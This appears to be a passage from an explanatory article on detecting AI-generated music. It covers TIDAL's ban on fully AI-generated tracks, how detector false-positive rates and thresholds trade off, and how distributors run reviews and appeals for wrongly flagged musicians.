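The recall figures are invented, and a real detector could lose much more or much less recall. In this example, the higher threshold wrongly flags 540 fewer human tracks but misses 6,000 more AI tracks, or about 11 for each human track no longer flagged. The higher threshold is worth using if wrongly flagging a human track does more than about 11 times as much harm as missing an AI one.

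For a distributor that rejects flagged music automatically, wrongly flagging a human musician is probably worse than missing a generated track. A wrong flag can block the musician's release, while most generated tracks get few listeners or none. This argument is weaker for generated tracks that bots stream for royalties.

If a rights auditor checks 500 recordings before a purchase and 20 of them are AI-generated, the lower threshold misses one and wrongly flags about five human recordings. The higher threshold misses four and probably flags at most one human recording. Since the auditor examines every flag anyway, the lower threshold adds a few checks and catches three more recordings that the buyer might not be able to copyright.

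The right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged track, so a vendor can't choose it without knowing that. A service can also use more than one threshold. iMusician's *AI false positives in music* explains that a platform may label a track, send it for review or let it pass, depending on the score. A distributor could hold tracks with middling scores for a person to check and reject only those with very high scores.

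### Why services want automation

TIDAL has the strictest policy of the large streaming services. From 9 December it will delete wholly AI-generated tracks and reject new ones, instead of tagging them and withholding royalties as it has since the summer. According to Houghton's *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (2026), the service classified 43% of the tracks it received over the previous 90 days as wholly AI-generated, and more than 60% on 6 November. It expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 submissions a day.

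If a reviewer spent five minutes on each rejection, TIDAL would need more than 800 reviewers working eight hours a day. Few of those hours would help listeners find music they want, because 96% of the tracks already tagged as AI had no streams in three months. A service handling this volume would probably have to automate most decisions.

Automation makes the false-positive rate very important. TIDAL uses a detector from Ircam Amplify, which claims that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.02% of human tracks. Boles (2026) notes in *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9* that nobody has audited this figure. Outside tests have found much higher rates. The detector flagged 7 of 150 human recordings (4.7%) in the 2025 experiment by Cros Vila and colleagues, and 9.0% in Liu and colleagues' test. Ircam Amplify may have improved its software since then.

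IBTimes UK's *Tidal's AI Purge Could Mistakenly Delete 290,000 Real Songs* (2026) gets its headline figure by taking 1% of the 29 million tracks that TIDAL expects to delete. The 1% seems to come from the vendor's claim of 99% accuracy. But a false-positive rate applies to human-made tracks, not flagged ones. TIDAL has tagged about 27 million tracks, or 6.3% of its catalogue, which leaves roughly 400 million:

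| False-positive rate | Human tracks wrongly flagged |
| - | - |
| 0.02% | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 400,000 |
| 1% | 4 million |

If the vendor's claim is right, the headline figure is too high. If the rate is really 1%, it is far too low.

If TIDAL has scanned its whole catalogue, its figures imply a false-positive rate of at most 6.3%, even if every tagged track is human. So the 9.0% rate from Liu and colleagues' test can't apply to the catalogue as a whole. The true rate is probably far below 6.3%, because at the current pace TIDAL would receive 27 million AI tracks in about eleven months.

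For new music, an error rate of 0.02% would mean about 22 wrong rejections a day, or some 8,000 a year. That would be impressive for a detector, but it would still turn away a lot of musicians by mistake.

### Review and appeals

TIDAL says it is limiting enforcement to wholly AI-generated recordings partly to reduce false positives. Boles found no description of an appeals process in reports about the ban. TIDAL has a form for musicians who think it has wrongly tagged a track, but the help page covers tags and royalties, not deletion. Ideally, TIDAL would notify artists and let them appeal before deleting anything.

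Appeals at other companies can take a lot of work. In *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?*, Ditto Music asks for evidence of how the music was made and evidence that the artist is real and active, such as a long social media history, concert footage or press coverage. The second kind favors established musicians over, for example, a teenager with no followers who records a song at home. It also doesn't prove much about the recording, because a well-known singer can use Suno.

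The distributor MusicHub acknowledges that "false detections are possible", but gives artists only seven days from the rejection notice to request a review. A musician who misses the email while on tour could lose the right to appeal, and a longer deadline would be only a small burden on MusicHub.

Reviewing only appeals would take far less time than reviewing every flag. At 22 wrong rejections a day and five minutes per appeal, TIDAL would spend under two hours a day on appeals from wrongly rejected musicians, although people who did use AI would also appeal. Reviewers should check session files and raw takes instead of judging by ear. Cyanite, which sells a detector, calls false positives the main risk and describes detection as support for a decision.

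Services can also prevent some mistakes by testing the detector on their own files, as the YouTube result suggests. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a service would need to test about 3,000 representative human tracks and get no flags. With Modulate's API, this would cost around $10 at list price.

A service that flags a song should also specify what kind of AI use it suspects. In September, a music platform automatically labeled a song by the Chinese singer Huang Tingting as AI-assisted. Her studio said people had written and sung it, and that AI had only helped process the audio late in production. The label wasn't strictly wrong, but listeners who saw it began to question the song. Li Xiaoying, a professor at the Communication University of China, has proposed separate labels for partly generated, fully generated and undetermined music, with a record of AI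 use in each task, from lyrics to mastering. The "undetermined" label would be useful when a service has a suspicious score but no other evidence.

With Modulate's separate scores, a distributor could tell a musician that the software flagged the vocals between 1:20 and 1:40, and ask for the raw vocal takes from that part of the song. That request would be much easier to answer than a general accusation of using AI.
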